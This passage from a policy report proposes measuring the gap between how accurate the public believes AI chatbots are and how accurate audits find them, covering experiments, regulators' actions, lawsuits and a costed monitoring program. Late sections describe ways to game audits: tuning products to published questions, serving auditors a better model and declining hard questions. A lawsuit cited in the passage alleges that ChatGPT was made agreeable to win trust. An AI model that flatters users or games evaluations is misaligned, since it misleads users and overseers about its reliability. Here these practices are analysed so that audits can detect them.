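|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | 95% | 85% | 92% | −10 to −3 points |
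| Advice | 85% | 80% | 87% | −5 to +2 points |
| Specialist questions | 70% | 70% | 77% | 0 to +7 points |
| All use | 87% | 80.5% | 87.5% | −6.5 to +0.5 points |

The overall gap almost disappears, but people whose estimates of AI accuracy on specialist questions were exactly right now overestimate it. If those questions are about medicine or law, the overestimates may do more harm than the better estimates on lookup questions do good. Researchers who asked only about "AI answers" in general would miss this.

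It also matters whether the advertisement affects everyone equally. In the first example, everyone starts at 85% and the truth is 90%. If the advertisement moves everyone to 92%, the average squared distance from the truth falls from 25 to 4. If it moves half the audience to 99% and leaves the other half at 85%, average belief is still 92%, but the average squared distance rises from 25 to 53.

### A mouse with imaginary AI

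AI washing means exaggerating how much a product uses AI or what its AI can do. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) tested its effects with an ordinary office mouse. In a laboratory, 28 students did three rounds of clicking on targets of various sizes and distances, with the rounds in random order. Before one round, the software told them that predictive AI would correct shaky movements and speed up long ones. Before another, they rested their left hand on a sensor that would supposedly let AI adjust the mouse to their pulse and sweat. The remaining round involved no claim of AI help. The mouse worked the same way throughout, and the sensor measured nothing.

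| | No AI | "Predictive AI" | "AI" with body sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload as rated afterward (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability as rated afterward (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Expectations rose by about 2 points on a 7-point scale, but the researchers found no reliable difference in performance or later ratings. The 10-point drop in usability with the sensor was significant in one statistical test but not in another that suited the data better. The drop might also have had nothing to do with AI, since one participant complained of having to concentrate on the hand on the sensor.

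The researchers asked about expectations only before the students used the mouse. The later questions were about effort and ease of use, so the answers don't show whether the students stopped believing in the AI. In interviews, most students said they had noticed the AI's help, describing the "predictive" mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected a deception. They seem to have kept their false belief after using the mouse, perhaps because the difference between a slightly better mouse and an ordinary one is hard to feel. With only 28 participants, the study could also have missed small effects on performance.

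The sensor and its more elaborate story raised expectations no more than the simple claim of predictive AI did. Superlatives may therefore add little once people hear that a product uses AI. However, people already know that ChatGPT is AI, and this experiment didn't vary the strength of the claim in a way that would show how much calling a chatbot "superhuman" adds to that.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Kosch and colleagues falsely told some people that an AI was adapting a word puzzle to them. According to von Felten and colleagues, these participants rated their performance higher both before and after the task, although it was no better. In another experiment they cite, people reacted faster when they thought an AI was helping, and describing the sham AI negatively did not lower their expectations.

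Langer and colleagues found that people considered a system more complex and competent when researchers called it "AI" instead of a "computer", but trusted it less for some uses. Leffrang and Müller labeled an ordinary statistical model "AI", which changed people's opinion of it but not how closely they followed its advice. A survey of trust might therefore miss a rise in believed accuracy, and neither trust nor believed accuracy would necessarily predict how much people rely on a system.

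### Star ratings and stated accuracy

Two experiments more closely resemble chatbot advertising, because people received information about how good an AI was before using it. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) had 365 people in the United Kingdom choose between a model with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Of the 173 people randomly assigned to also see an energy label favoring the three-star model, 39% chose that model, compared with 5% of those who saw only the stars.

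Among people who saw the energy label, those who chose a three-star model gave its quality a median rating of 5.00 out of 7 after using it, and those who chose a five-star model gave it 5.33. Their median satisfaction ratings were 5.33 and 6.00, respectively. Both groups wrote a similar number of prompts. Klesel and Messer attribute the lower ratings to a placebo effect, in which expectation alone changes the experience. But people chose their own model, and those who care most about energy use may think less of AI to begin with.

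Since the researchers did assign the energy label at random, they could get better evidence from the same data by comparing the average ratings of everyone who saw the label with those of everyone who didn't. The label moved about 35% of people from five stars to three. If it lowered average quality ratings by 0.1 points, and did so only by changing which model people chose, then ratings from the people who switched fell by 0.1/0.35, or about 0.3 points, on average.

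*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether a model's stated accuracy affects how much people rely on it. People predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model, and different groups were told different accuracy rates. They followed the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but this effect shrank after they saw how well it did. Chatbot users seldom learn which answers were right, so a company's claims could influence them for longer.

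When people can't check an AI's output, they may believe it. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people invented predictions about their own investing, supposedly from AI, astrology or a personality test. In a baseline group that received favorable predictions, the estimated validity rating was 5.10 out of 7 for AI and 0.66 points lower for astrology. People with a better opinion of AI found its predictions more convincing. Advertising that improves opinions of AI might therefore make people believe false answers more readily. But the study didn't vary advertising, and people who think well of AI may just be more trusting in general.

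### When "AI" puts customers off

Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024), in *Adverse Impacts of Revealing the Presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" Technology*, found that people were less willing to buy products whose descriptions mentioned AI. This doesn't mean that they thought the products were less accurate, since they may have had other reasons, such as concerns about privacy.

*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) studied how people react when they learn that a company has lied about using AI. Its 401 American participants imagined choosing a health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In the story, the insurer later covered less of their medical costs than they had expected, and they learned whether it had really used AI to calculate the coverage. Participants then rated how likely they would be to renew, from 1 to 7.

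| | Insurer turned out to use AI | Insurer turned out not to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had claimed to use AI | 2.04 | 2.22 |
| Had claimed not to use AI | 1.95 | 3.06 |

Whether false boasting had an effect depends on which honest insurer is used for comparison. The researchers conclude that it had none, because people punished the insurer that boasted falsely (2.22) no more than the one that truthfully claimed to use AI (2.04). But the two insurers that didn't use AI differed only in what they had claimed, and people were 0.84 points less willing to renew with the one that boasted falsely (margin of error about 0.4).

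The experiment can't show whether exaggerating an AI's abilities works on customers who don't know the truth, because every participant learned the truth before rating the insurer. To test that, the researchers would have needed groups that rated the insurer after hearing only its claim. They also didn't ask participants how accurate they thought the insurer's AI was, so the results don't measure calibration.

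### A "superhuman" label tested on simulated people

*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) tests whether players of the strategy game StarCraft II react differently to an AI opponent when they know it is superhuman. However, most of its "participants" were personas that Google's Gemini model played from written descriptions, such as a cautious beginner or a skilled expert. The researchers call the persona results "preliminary and hypothesis-generating".

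They also ran a study with 32 real players, which can be used to check the simulation. Ratings used a 1-to-5 scale. For the real players, both figures in each pair are for a superhuman opponent.

| | Personas: not told, then told | Real players: not told, then told |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' trust | 2.45, 4.50 | 3.50, 4.80 |
| Experts' trust | 1.70, 4.35 | 3.25, 4.60 |
| Novices' rating of fairness | 1.85, 3.65 | 3.50, 2.20 |
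| Experts' rating of fairness | 1.55, 3.45 | 3.75, 3.00 |

The personas got the direction right for trust in these two groups but exaggerated the effect, and they got the direction wrong for fairness. Real players of intermediate skill also trusted the opponent less when they knew it was superhuman (3.00 instead of 3.75). These comparisons are rough because the 32 players were split across three skill levels and three conditions, with only three or four in each group. With four people whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error is at least 1.5 points. Neither part of the study is good evidence of how the public would react.

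When Chua and colleagues had personas use a chatbot that boasted of its advanced reasoning, trust rose from 3.50 to 4.45 among novices and fell from 2.05 to 1.35 among experts. This hypothesis deserves a test with real people, because if they responded the same way, advertising could push the public's beliefs further apart while hardly changing the average.

### What drivers infer from "Autopilot"

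Driver assistance is probably the closest real market to advertised superhuman intelligence, because carmakers have sold it for years under names that suggest more than it can do. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization funded by American insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five such systems, telling them only the names. All five systems needed the driver's constant attention, but 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Tesla's Autopilot, compared with 33% or less for each of the others.

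One of those other systems was Cadillac's Super Cruise, designed for hands-free driving on certain highways. Drivers therefore tended to credit Autopilot with an ability it lacked, and most didn't realize that Super Cruise had it. The name may not explain the whole difference, because many respondents had surely heard of Autopilot before, and their answers also reflected news stories, Tesla's other marketing and remarks by its chief executive. An experimenter could isolate the name's effect by giving an unfamiliar system different names.

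California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading. It threatened to suspend the company's license to sell cars in the state for 30 days, but dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing there. If somebody had surveyed Californians before and after the change, the results could have shown whether people's beliefs change when a misleading name disappears.

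The comparison with chatbots is limited because "Autopilot" suggests fairly definitely what the driver can stop doing, while "PhD-level" leaves people to work out whether an answer needs checking. A driver also notices at once when the car drifts out of its lane, unlike someone who reads a false date in a chatbot's answer. The survey measured only what people infer from a name, so it can't show how many owners of these cars took their hands off the wheel.

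### A copy test for superhuman claims

There is fairly good evidence that describing a product as AI can raise people's expectations before they use it. The evidence is much weaker on whether people still hold those beliefs after using it, and on whether claims of superhuman ability make people rely on AI more. A single copy test could measure all of this. Researchers would show an advertisement to one group and a control version to another, then compare what each group believes.

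The researchers would randomly assign a national sample to watch one of three 30-second advertisements for the free version of ChatGPT. In the control version, people use it to plan a dinner, and there is no claim about its ability. In the second, a narrator calls it "a PhD-level expert in everything". In the third, the narrator makes only a true claim, that OpenAI's AI has proved a conjecture that mathematicians couldn't. The pictures and music should otherwise match. The control group needs to see an advertisement too, because being reminded of the product might by itself change people's answers.

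The researchers should place the advertisement among several for unrelated products to disguise the study's purpose. Participants would first describe in their own words what they took the advertisement to mean, before any question could suggest an answer. They would then estimate how many of 100 answers are right for mathematics, health, voting and simple lookup, using the model questionnaire's definition of a right answer. If the true claim about mathematics also raised estimates for voting, people would be generalizing from one task to another. An audit in the same week would show whether this made their estimates more or less accurate.

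The number of people needed in each group depends on *s*, the standard deviation of their estimates, and *d*, the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it,

people per group = 15.7 × *s*²/*d*²

Estimates of this kind have had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Asking everyone for an estimate at least a week before they see the advertisement would reduce the number of participants needed, by 36% (0.6²) if the earlier and later estimates correlate at 0.6.

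| Smallest effect worth detecting | People per group | People per group with an earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 840 | 540 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | 1,210 |
| 1 point | 7,590 | 4,860 |

The earlier estimate might also make people suspicious or more attentive, so it should be one question in a longer survey about other subjects. The researchers should announce in advance which result matters most. For calibration, this should be the change in how far people's estimates are from the AI's measured accuracy, not just the change in the estimates themselves.

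Next, participants would answer six two-option questions, see ChatGPT's real answers and answer again. Three of ChatGPT's answers should be right and three wrong, because a random draw would contain few errors to resist. If each group has 850 people who are right 60% of the time on their own, each group would have about 1,530 chances to resist harmful advice, and the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. With randomly drawn questions, of which ChatGPT got 80% right, each group would have only about 610 chances, and the margin would be 5.6 points. Both margins assume that the cases are independent, so the real margins would be somewhat larger.

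Four weeks later, the researchers would repeat the estimates and the reliance task with new questions, without showing the advertisement again. If 70% of participants came back, each group would need 1,200 people at the start to end with 840. Some people might remember and repeat their first estimate, which would make the effect look more durable than it is. To check for this, the researchers could ask another random group for estimates only at the follow-up.

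Even in this experiment, participants would watch the advertisement once, probably from beginning to end, while a real audience might half-notice it thirty times over a month. The effect of a whole campaign could be larger or smaller than the effect the experiment measures.

### Measuring a real campaign

A pollster could measure beliefs before and after a real campaign, but companies often make their boldest claims when they release a new model. Suppose believed accuracy rises by 4 points in the month after a launch. The advertising may have caused this, or people may have used the new model and noticed that it was better. Auditing the old and new models would show how the gap between believed and actual accuracy changed, but not how much the advertising contributed.

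News coverage causes a similar problem. The BBC and Axios both put company claims in their headlines, so people who never saw an advertisement may have read "PhD level" anyway. Asking people whether they remember the campaign doesn't solve this, because those who already use and like ChatGPT are more likely to notice and remember its advertisements.

One solution is for the company to advertise in some regions a month before others. The new model and the national news would reach every region at the same time. If believed accuracy rose by 5 points where the campaign was running and by 3 points elsewhere, the estimated effect of the advertising would be 2 points. This comparison needs a large sample, because it involves four averages, each with its own error. For an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect, the pollster would have to survey about 3,800 people in each set of regions both before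 and after the campaign began. The pollster would also need many regions, since a local news story could easily change opinion in one or two of them.

An online platform could run a cleaner test by withholding the campaign from a random group of its users and surveying both groups. The groups would differ only in whether the platform tried to show them the advertisements. But if 40% of the targeted users saw an advertisement, a 3-point effect on those who saw it would produce a difference of only 1.2 points between the groups, and detecting that would require about 5,300 people in each group.

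Researchers without a company's cooperation could look for advertising campaigns that started when no new model was released, and for new models released with little advertising. They could also study people who don't use chatbots. If non-users' estimates of chatbots' accuracy rose as much as users' did after a launch, direct experience of the new model would not explain the rise among non-users, though they could still have heard about it from friends who use it.

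## What regulators could monitor

Several public bodies already monitor what companies claim about AI or what people think of it, but none of them seems to measure whether the public knows how often AI is wrong. Advertising regulators check claims against the evidence but usually don't measure how many people believe them. Official surveys record attitudes without comparing them to AI's accuracy.

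### Britain's advertising regulator

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the British advertising industry's code, has software that collects more than 3 million online advertisements a month. In *‘AI’ as a Marketing Term* (2024), the ASA reported finding about 16,000 distinct advertisements relating to AI between July and September 2024. Of these, 68% were for business products. Another 13% were for products built around AI, such as chatbots and tutoring apps, and 9% were for older kinds of consumer product with AI features, such as phones and cameras.

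About 70% of the claims for phones, cameras and similar products were general, such as "AI-powered", and left an auditor little to test. The other 30% named a function, such as translating calls live. Advertisements for chatbots and other products built around AI tended to be more specific. There were 2,100 of these advertisements, from only 225 companies, so a small team could read them all.

The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* (August 2026) tells advertisers to hold evidence for any objective claim about what an AI product can do. If a diet app claims to work out the nutrients in a meal from a photo, for example, the company needs evidence that the app does so accurately. The ASA tolerates puffery, such as a car insurer's claim that its policy "really solves your problems". Its separate advice, *AI as a marketing term*, adds that companies need good evidence to claim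 that an AI product beats one without AI. They also can't blame an outside developer if the product doesn't work as promised, which matters because many companies build their assistants on somebody else's model.

The code covers advertisements, not the products themselves. A chatbot could get half of all medication questions wrong without any breach, as long as its advertisements didn't mislead people about its accuracy.

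### Workado and later American cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims. Free Press (2026), a group that campaigns on media policy, explains that the FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it concerned something important to them. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the claim deceived any particular customer.

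Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but in April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. A customer who believed the advertisement would have had an accuracy gap of +45 points.

The FTC (2025) also alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model only for academic writing, but claimed the tool was over 98% accurate on all types of AI-generated text. The tool may well have done better on academic writing, in which case a true claim would have had to specify that type of text.

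The FTC later finalized an order that bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC a compliance report each year for four years. Each violation can cost it up to $53,088. The order doesn't require anyone to find out what customers believed before or after the email.

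It is also unclear how much evidence an accuracy claim needs. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

The FTC still brings such cases, but most don't involve the general public. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 since 2024, and seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. One of them was against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, which had sold advertisers an AI service that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices. The FTC alleged that the firms had no such technology and were reselling email lists. The FTC (2026) finalized orders in August 2026 requiring the three firms to pay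 $930,000.

DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) describes the FTC's case against Growth Cave, which told consumers its AI would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course. According to the FTC, customers had to upload advertisements and set appointments by hand. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against the AI company Rytr and criticized part of the original complaint as too broad. None of these cases was about how often a major chatbot gives right answers.

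### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws against OpenAI, the maker of the most popular chatbot. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and that OpenAI misleads people about how well it tests the product for safety. The states also argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users.

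Florida came close to alleging an accuracy gap when it sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a farm, fix cars and manage health care, and quotes Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida objects that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and alleges that ChatGPT can't perform as the marketing leads consumers to expect.

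However, Florida's evidence on reliability documents AI errors, not what Floridians believed about AI's reliability. Florida also overstates some of the errors. It cites the EBU and BBC audit as finding that about 45% of questions about world events produce errors, but that figure includes poor sourcing and missing context. OpenAI had also replaced the model tested in that audit long before Florida sued.

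Florida also cites a trial as showing that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves. This is apparently the 1,298-person trial that Blanchard and colleagues describe, but in that trial the models did far better alone than when people used them. Regular official accuracy figures would help both sides in such cases, because neither would have to rely on an old audit of something slightly different.

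### Surveys as evidence

The FTC can compare an advertisement's explicit claims with the facts. For implied claims, it can rely on its own reading when the meaning is reasonably clear, but it may also use a copy test, a survey of what people took the advertisement to mean. Companies that sue a competitor over an implied claim usually need such a survey. American courts have often accepted one as evidence of deception if about 15% or more of people take away the false message, after subtracting the percentage of a control group who do.

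The FTC has occasionally used surveys of what people believe. In the 1970s, it relied partly on them to show that decades of advertising had convinced people that Listerine mouthwash helped against colds. It ordered the manufacturer to correct the claim in future advertisements, and a federal appeals court largely upheld the order in 1977.

The Listerine case is a useful precedent because regulators treated a false belief as something that can outlast the advertisement. But AI's accuracy is a percentage, unlike the yes-or-no question of whether a cold remedy works. A survey showing that people took "PhD-level" to mean "reliable" would help a lawyer prove deception, but wouldn't show whether they think 80% or 99% of answers are right.

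### Ofcom and the EU AI Act

The British regulator Ofcom has a legal basis for measuring whether people know how often AI is wrong. Section 11 of the Communications Act 2003 requires it to promote media literacy, and section 14 requires it to arrange research on the subject. The Online Safety Act 2023 extended the media literacy duty to helping people establish the "reliability, accuracy and authenticity" of content on regulated services, which include search engines. Ofcom has said AI tools that search several websites count as search services. It could therefore ask people how accurate they think AI search summaries are and compare their answers with the summaries' measured accuracy, though neither act requires this.

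Ofcom has compared people's confidence with their performance before. In research it published in 2022, about seven in ten adults were confident that they could identify misinformation, but only about two in ten recognized a genuine social media post without making mistakes. The research didn't measure an accuracy gap, because nobody estimated how many posts were genuine.

The European Union's AI Act has provisions on literacy and transparency, but they don't require anyone to measure public beliefs. The 2024 version of Article 4 required companies to ensure that their staff, and others who operate AI for them, know enough about AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that it and national governments should instead encourage companies to do this. Neither version covers the general public.

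Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to label certain AI-generated content. A company can meet these requirements without saying how often its chatbot is wrong. Article 15 is more relevant because it requires companies to declare the accuracy of AI systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. Chatbots that answer everyday questions usually aren't in that class. Article 15 also directs the Commission to encourage better methods for measuring accuracy, which could help auditors.

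### A monitoring program

An American program could have five parts and would cost about $2 million a year.

| Part | Who would run it | Size | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly audit | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 4 free products, 1,000 answers each | $890,000 |
| Yearly survey | Independent polling organization | 4,000 adults | $300,000 |
| Yearly reliance experiment | University team | 1,500 of the survey's respondents | $120,000 |
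| Register of advertising claims | FTC | About 10,000 advertisements a quarter | $500,000 |
| Copy tests | FTC | 3 campaigns a year, 1,680 people each | $230,000 |

The costs are based on assumed rates of $60 an hour for graders and reviewers, $200,000 a year for a full-time employee (including overheads), $50 for a 15-minute interview with a randomly recruited person, and $15 for a short interview with a volunteer from an online panel. Actual prices could easily differ by half. In Britain, Ofcom could commission the survey and the experiment, and the ASA could run the register and copy tests, but the government would have to choose an auditor.

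In a quarterly audit, NIST, a federal agency that already evaluates AI models, would ask each of the four most-used free products 200 questions on each of five tasks: simple lookup, general health, medication, voting and money. A qualified person would spend 15 minutes grading each answer, and a second person would independently grade a fifth of them. The grading would take 1,200 hours a quarter and cost $288,000 a year. Three employees to write questions and manage the work would cost another $600,000 a year.

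If a product is right 80% of the time, the margin of error for one task is about 5.5 points. A fall of 8 points between quarters should prompt action once NIST has confirmed it with 200 new questions. Confirmation is needed because, with 20 combinations of product and task, chance alone would produce a fall that large about once every two quarters. NIST should publish results and graded answers on dates it announces in advance, and withhold only the questions it plans to repeat.

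Survey respondents would estimate, for each of the five tasks, how many of 100 answers from the country's most-used free chatbot are right. They would then judge eight answers. The interviews would cost $200,000, and design and analysis another $100,000. If weighting reduces precision as much as it did in the AP-NORC poll, 4,000 interviews would be as precise as about 2,200 from a simple random sample. The pollster would then have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change in believed accuracy.

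A gap of 10 points or more in either direction should prompt an investigation, since the gap for one task would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points. The pollster should publish the spread of estimates as well as the average, with separate figures for users and non-users.

**The reliance experiment.** Two weeks later, 1,500 of the respondents would answer six questions, see a chatbot's real answers, and answer again. At $30 each, the respondents would cost $45,000, and the researchers' time would cost about $75,000. The university should always publish the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance together. If the rate at which people resist harmful advice falls by more than 5 points from the previous year, and the rate at which they accept helpful corrections doesn't rise correspondingly, the regulator should find out why.

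Each entry in a register of AI advertisements would record the advertisement's exact words, the product, the dates, the task it mentions or implies, the company's evidence, and the latest audit result for that task. The FTC can already order companies to file reports about their business, so it could ask the largest advertisers for their campaigns and spending. Ten thousand advertisements would be nearly three times the number of consumer advertisements about AI that the ASA found in one quarter of 2024. Reviewing that many at five minutes each would cost $200,000 a year, and the software and its engineers might cost $300,000.

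The FTC should publish each entry after giving the company two weeks to reply. It should investigate any company that claims an accuracy above the audited figure by more than the margin of error, or that can't produce evidence for a specific claim.

Each year the FTC would run copy tests on the three advertising campaigns with the largest budgets. In each test, 840 people would see the advertisement and another 840 would see a control version. Each test would cost about $76,000 for interviews and $50,000 for design. The FTC should act if an advertisement pushes people's average estimate of AI accuracy at least 3 points further above measured accuracy on any task, or if the share of people who take away a false claim is at least 15 points higher than in the control group. It should publish every test, including those that find no effect, so that readers don't overestimate how often advertisements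 mislead people.

### A gap of +15 points on medication questions

Suppose the survey finds that people think 85% of ChatGPT's answers about medication are right, and the audit finds that 70% are. The gap is +15 points, but because the audit graded only 200 such answers, the true gap could be from about +9 to +21 points. The regulator should first ask NIST to grade another 400 answers. If accuracy is still 70%, the margin of error falls from 6.4 points to 3.8.

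The regulator would then look at what the wrong answers have in common. Of the 180 wrong answers out of 600, perhaps 60 contained a false statement and 120 left out something important, such as a dangerous interaction with another drug. Florida alleges that a Texas teenager died in 2025 after ChatGPT advised him that it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax.

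The regulator also needs to know whether people act on these answers. A person who overestimates ChatGPT but always asks a pharmacist is in little danger. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that Scott Winters followed ChatGPT's advice to stay in a recliner and wait for at least eight more dizzy spells before seeking help, and that he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism about two weeks later. A special round of the reliance experiment with questions about medication could show how often people follow wrong answers that a pharmacist would correct. The researchers would have to tell participants the right answers before they leave.

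Finally, the regulator would look for the source of the belief. A copy test can estimate the effect of any large campaign in the register that shows ChatGPT giving medication advice. If people who see the advertisement give estimates 3 points higher than the control group, the campaign explains only about a fifth of the gap on this evidence, though repeated exposure might have a larger effect. Withdrawing the campaign would then leave most of the gap in place.

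If OpenAI can't support what the advertisement implies about medication, the FTC can seek an order like the one against Workado, and perhaps a correction like Listerine's. But the gap by itself doesn't prove that any company deceived anyone, because people may have formed their belief from news reports or from good answers on other subjects.

Most of the errors are failures to mention drug interactions, so a change to the product would probably do more good. ChatGPT could ask what else the person takes before it answers, or show a warning on answers about combining drugs. General notices that AI can make mistakes have done poorly in trials, so a warning should appear where errors are common and say what to check. OpenAI or the regulator should test the warning first, since it could do harm if it also discourages people from following correct advice about their medicine.

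Public information is a good way to address the part of the gap that companies' claims don't explain. For example, pharmacies could display a notice that about 3 in 10 of ChatGPT's answers to medication questions contained a serious mistake or omission in the latest audit, and that a pharmacist can check an answer for free. The table shows what could happen if OpenAI cut the number of answers with omissions from 120 to 60 and the notices then lowered people's estimates by 4 points.

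| | Believed accuracy | Measured accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85% | 70% | +15 points |
| After the product improves | 85% | 80% | +5 points |
| After the notices as well | 81% | 80% | +1 point |

If accuracy improves, the pharmacies must update their notices, because a notice that still said "3 in 10" would encourage people to underestimate ChatGPT. The next survey should also check whether people's estimates of accuracy fell for simple lookup, where they may have been right to be confident.

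### Free speech and paternalism

Americans have already argued about whether the government should judge the accuracy of AI. In July 2026, after President Trump ordered it to address the subject, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the policy, companies that distort an AI's answers to serve undisclosed ideological goals may be deceiving their customers. Public comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not seem to have issued a final version since.

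The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy has little to do with calibration. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that it targets only deliberate decisions to put some other goal ahead of accuracy without telling users, not ordinary hallucinations. The policy could apply to a developer that secretly altered 1% of its chatbot's answers, but would not apply to one whose chatbot was wrong 30% of the time because of technical limits.

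Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign for civil liberties in technology, argue that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC an arbiter of truth. They compare it to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editing or carry a disclaimer. They also point out that the FTC asserts what consumers expect without citing a survey, although it demands evidence from advertisers. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller calls the proposal paternalistic and recalls that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced".

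Other critics object to the FTC's idea of accuracy. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI and what "accurate" means. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects to the FTC's assumption that correcting an AI system's biases makes it less accurate.

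These criticisms are much weaker against a monitoring program than against the FTC's proposal. An audit doesn't forbid any answer or require a company to change its product, and readers can ignore the results. The survey would also give the FTC the evidence about consumers that critics say it lacks. Public Knowledge and its allies accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, even though they think accuracy is an incoherent standard for a language model as a whole. The audit should therefore stick to questions with checkable answers, such as a filing deadline or a maximum dose, and leave out contested political questions.

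The critics accept some enforcement. Fentonmiller approves of the actions against Workado and DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Both actions concerned what a company said about its product.

The free speech objection is stronger against compulsory warnings. American courts generally let the government require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial settings. A recent audit result for a named task might qualify, but a company that disputes the grading would argue that the result is controversial. Public Knowledge and its allies think required disclosure of benchmark results could eventually be lawful, but today's benchmarks are too flawed. They are more open to using benchmarks to support claims companies already choose to make, which is how the register would use the audit.

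Critics could fairly call the program paternalistic if the regulator tried to make people trust AI less or use it less, so the program shouldn't set a target for either. Someone who knows that 30% of medication answers are wrong and still follows them has made an informed choice, though perhaps a bad one. The regulator should also correct underestimates of AI's accuracy as readily as overestimates. If people thought 60% of answers about voting were right when 90% were, it should tell them the correct figure.

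### Cost and political pressure

If Gottfried and colleagues' 49% is right, about 130 million American adults use chatbots, and the program would cost less than 2 cents a year for each of them. The estimate depends most on grading time. If an answer took an hour to grade instead of 15 minutes, the total would rise from about $2.0 million to $2.9 million. A regulator that doubts the program's value could start with one product and two tasks. It would pay about $29,000 a year to grade 400 answers a quarter, plus an employee's salary and the price of adding two questions to an existing survey.

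Politics is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the FTC's two members, both Republicans, approved the AI proposal after a presidential order. It adds that commissioners are likely to follow the president's priorities more closely when he can remove them at will. Official statistics are also subject to political pressure. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures.

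An administration could influence an accuracy score without falsifying any grades, by adding questions that a company it dislikes answers badly or by delaying a report until after an election. Fixed publication dates and a written rule for selecting questions would make such interference easier to notice. The organization that grades answers should be separate from the one that brings cases against companies. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, so it isn't fully independent. A university or consumer organization should therefore regrade a random sample of answers each year. If the two accuracy figures differed by more than chance could explain, readers would know that at least one was wrong.

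### Companies that tune their products to the audit

Once a score matters, companies will try to raise it. This is welcome if they make the product better at answering medication questions, but a problem if they improve only the answers to questions they expect in the audit.

NIST could detect whether a company has tuned its product to the published questions by mixing some from earlier quarters with new ones of the same kind. If a product gets 92% of the published questions right and 81% of the new ones, only the 81% should count. NIST should also use ordinary accounts from many locations, so that a company can't easily recognize the auditor and give it a better model.

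A company could also raise its score by having the product decline difficult questions. If a chatbot answers 150 out of 200 questions and gets 135 right, 90% of its answers are right, but it has correctly answered only 67.5% of all the questions. NIST should publish both figures. Declining can be the right choice when the chatbot doesn't know the answer, but the user still doesn't get the help they needed.

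### The score as an advertisement

A company with a good result will want to advertise it, and "91% accurate in government tests" would sound more convincing than anything the company could say for itself. If the 91% came from simple lookup questions, people might assume it also applied to medication questions, where the same product was right 70% of the time. Workado's claim had a similar problem, because it applied one figure to all kinds of text.

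NIST could reduce this risk by publishing a result for each task and no overall score or ranking. It could also require companies that use its name to state the task, the date and the number of wrong answers out of 100 as prominently as the score. The FTC could then include these advertisements in its copy tests. If an advertisement with an official score for lookup moved people's estimates for lookup up towards the truth and didn't change their estimates for medication, the company would be paying for some of the regulator's work of informing the public. If the advertisement also raised their estimates for medication, NIST should change the wording it allows.
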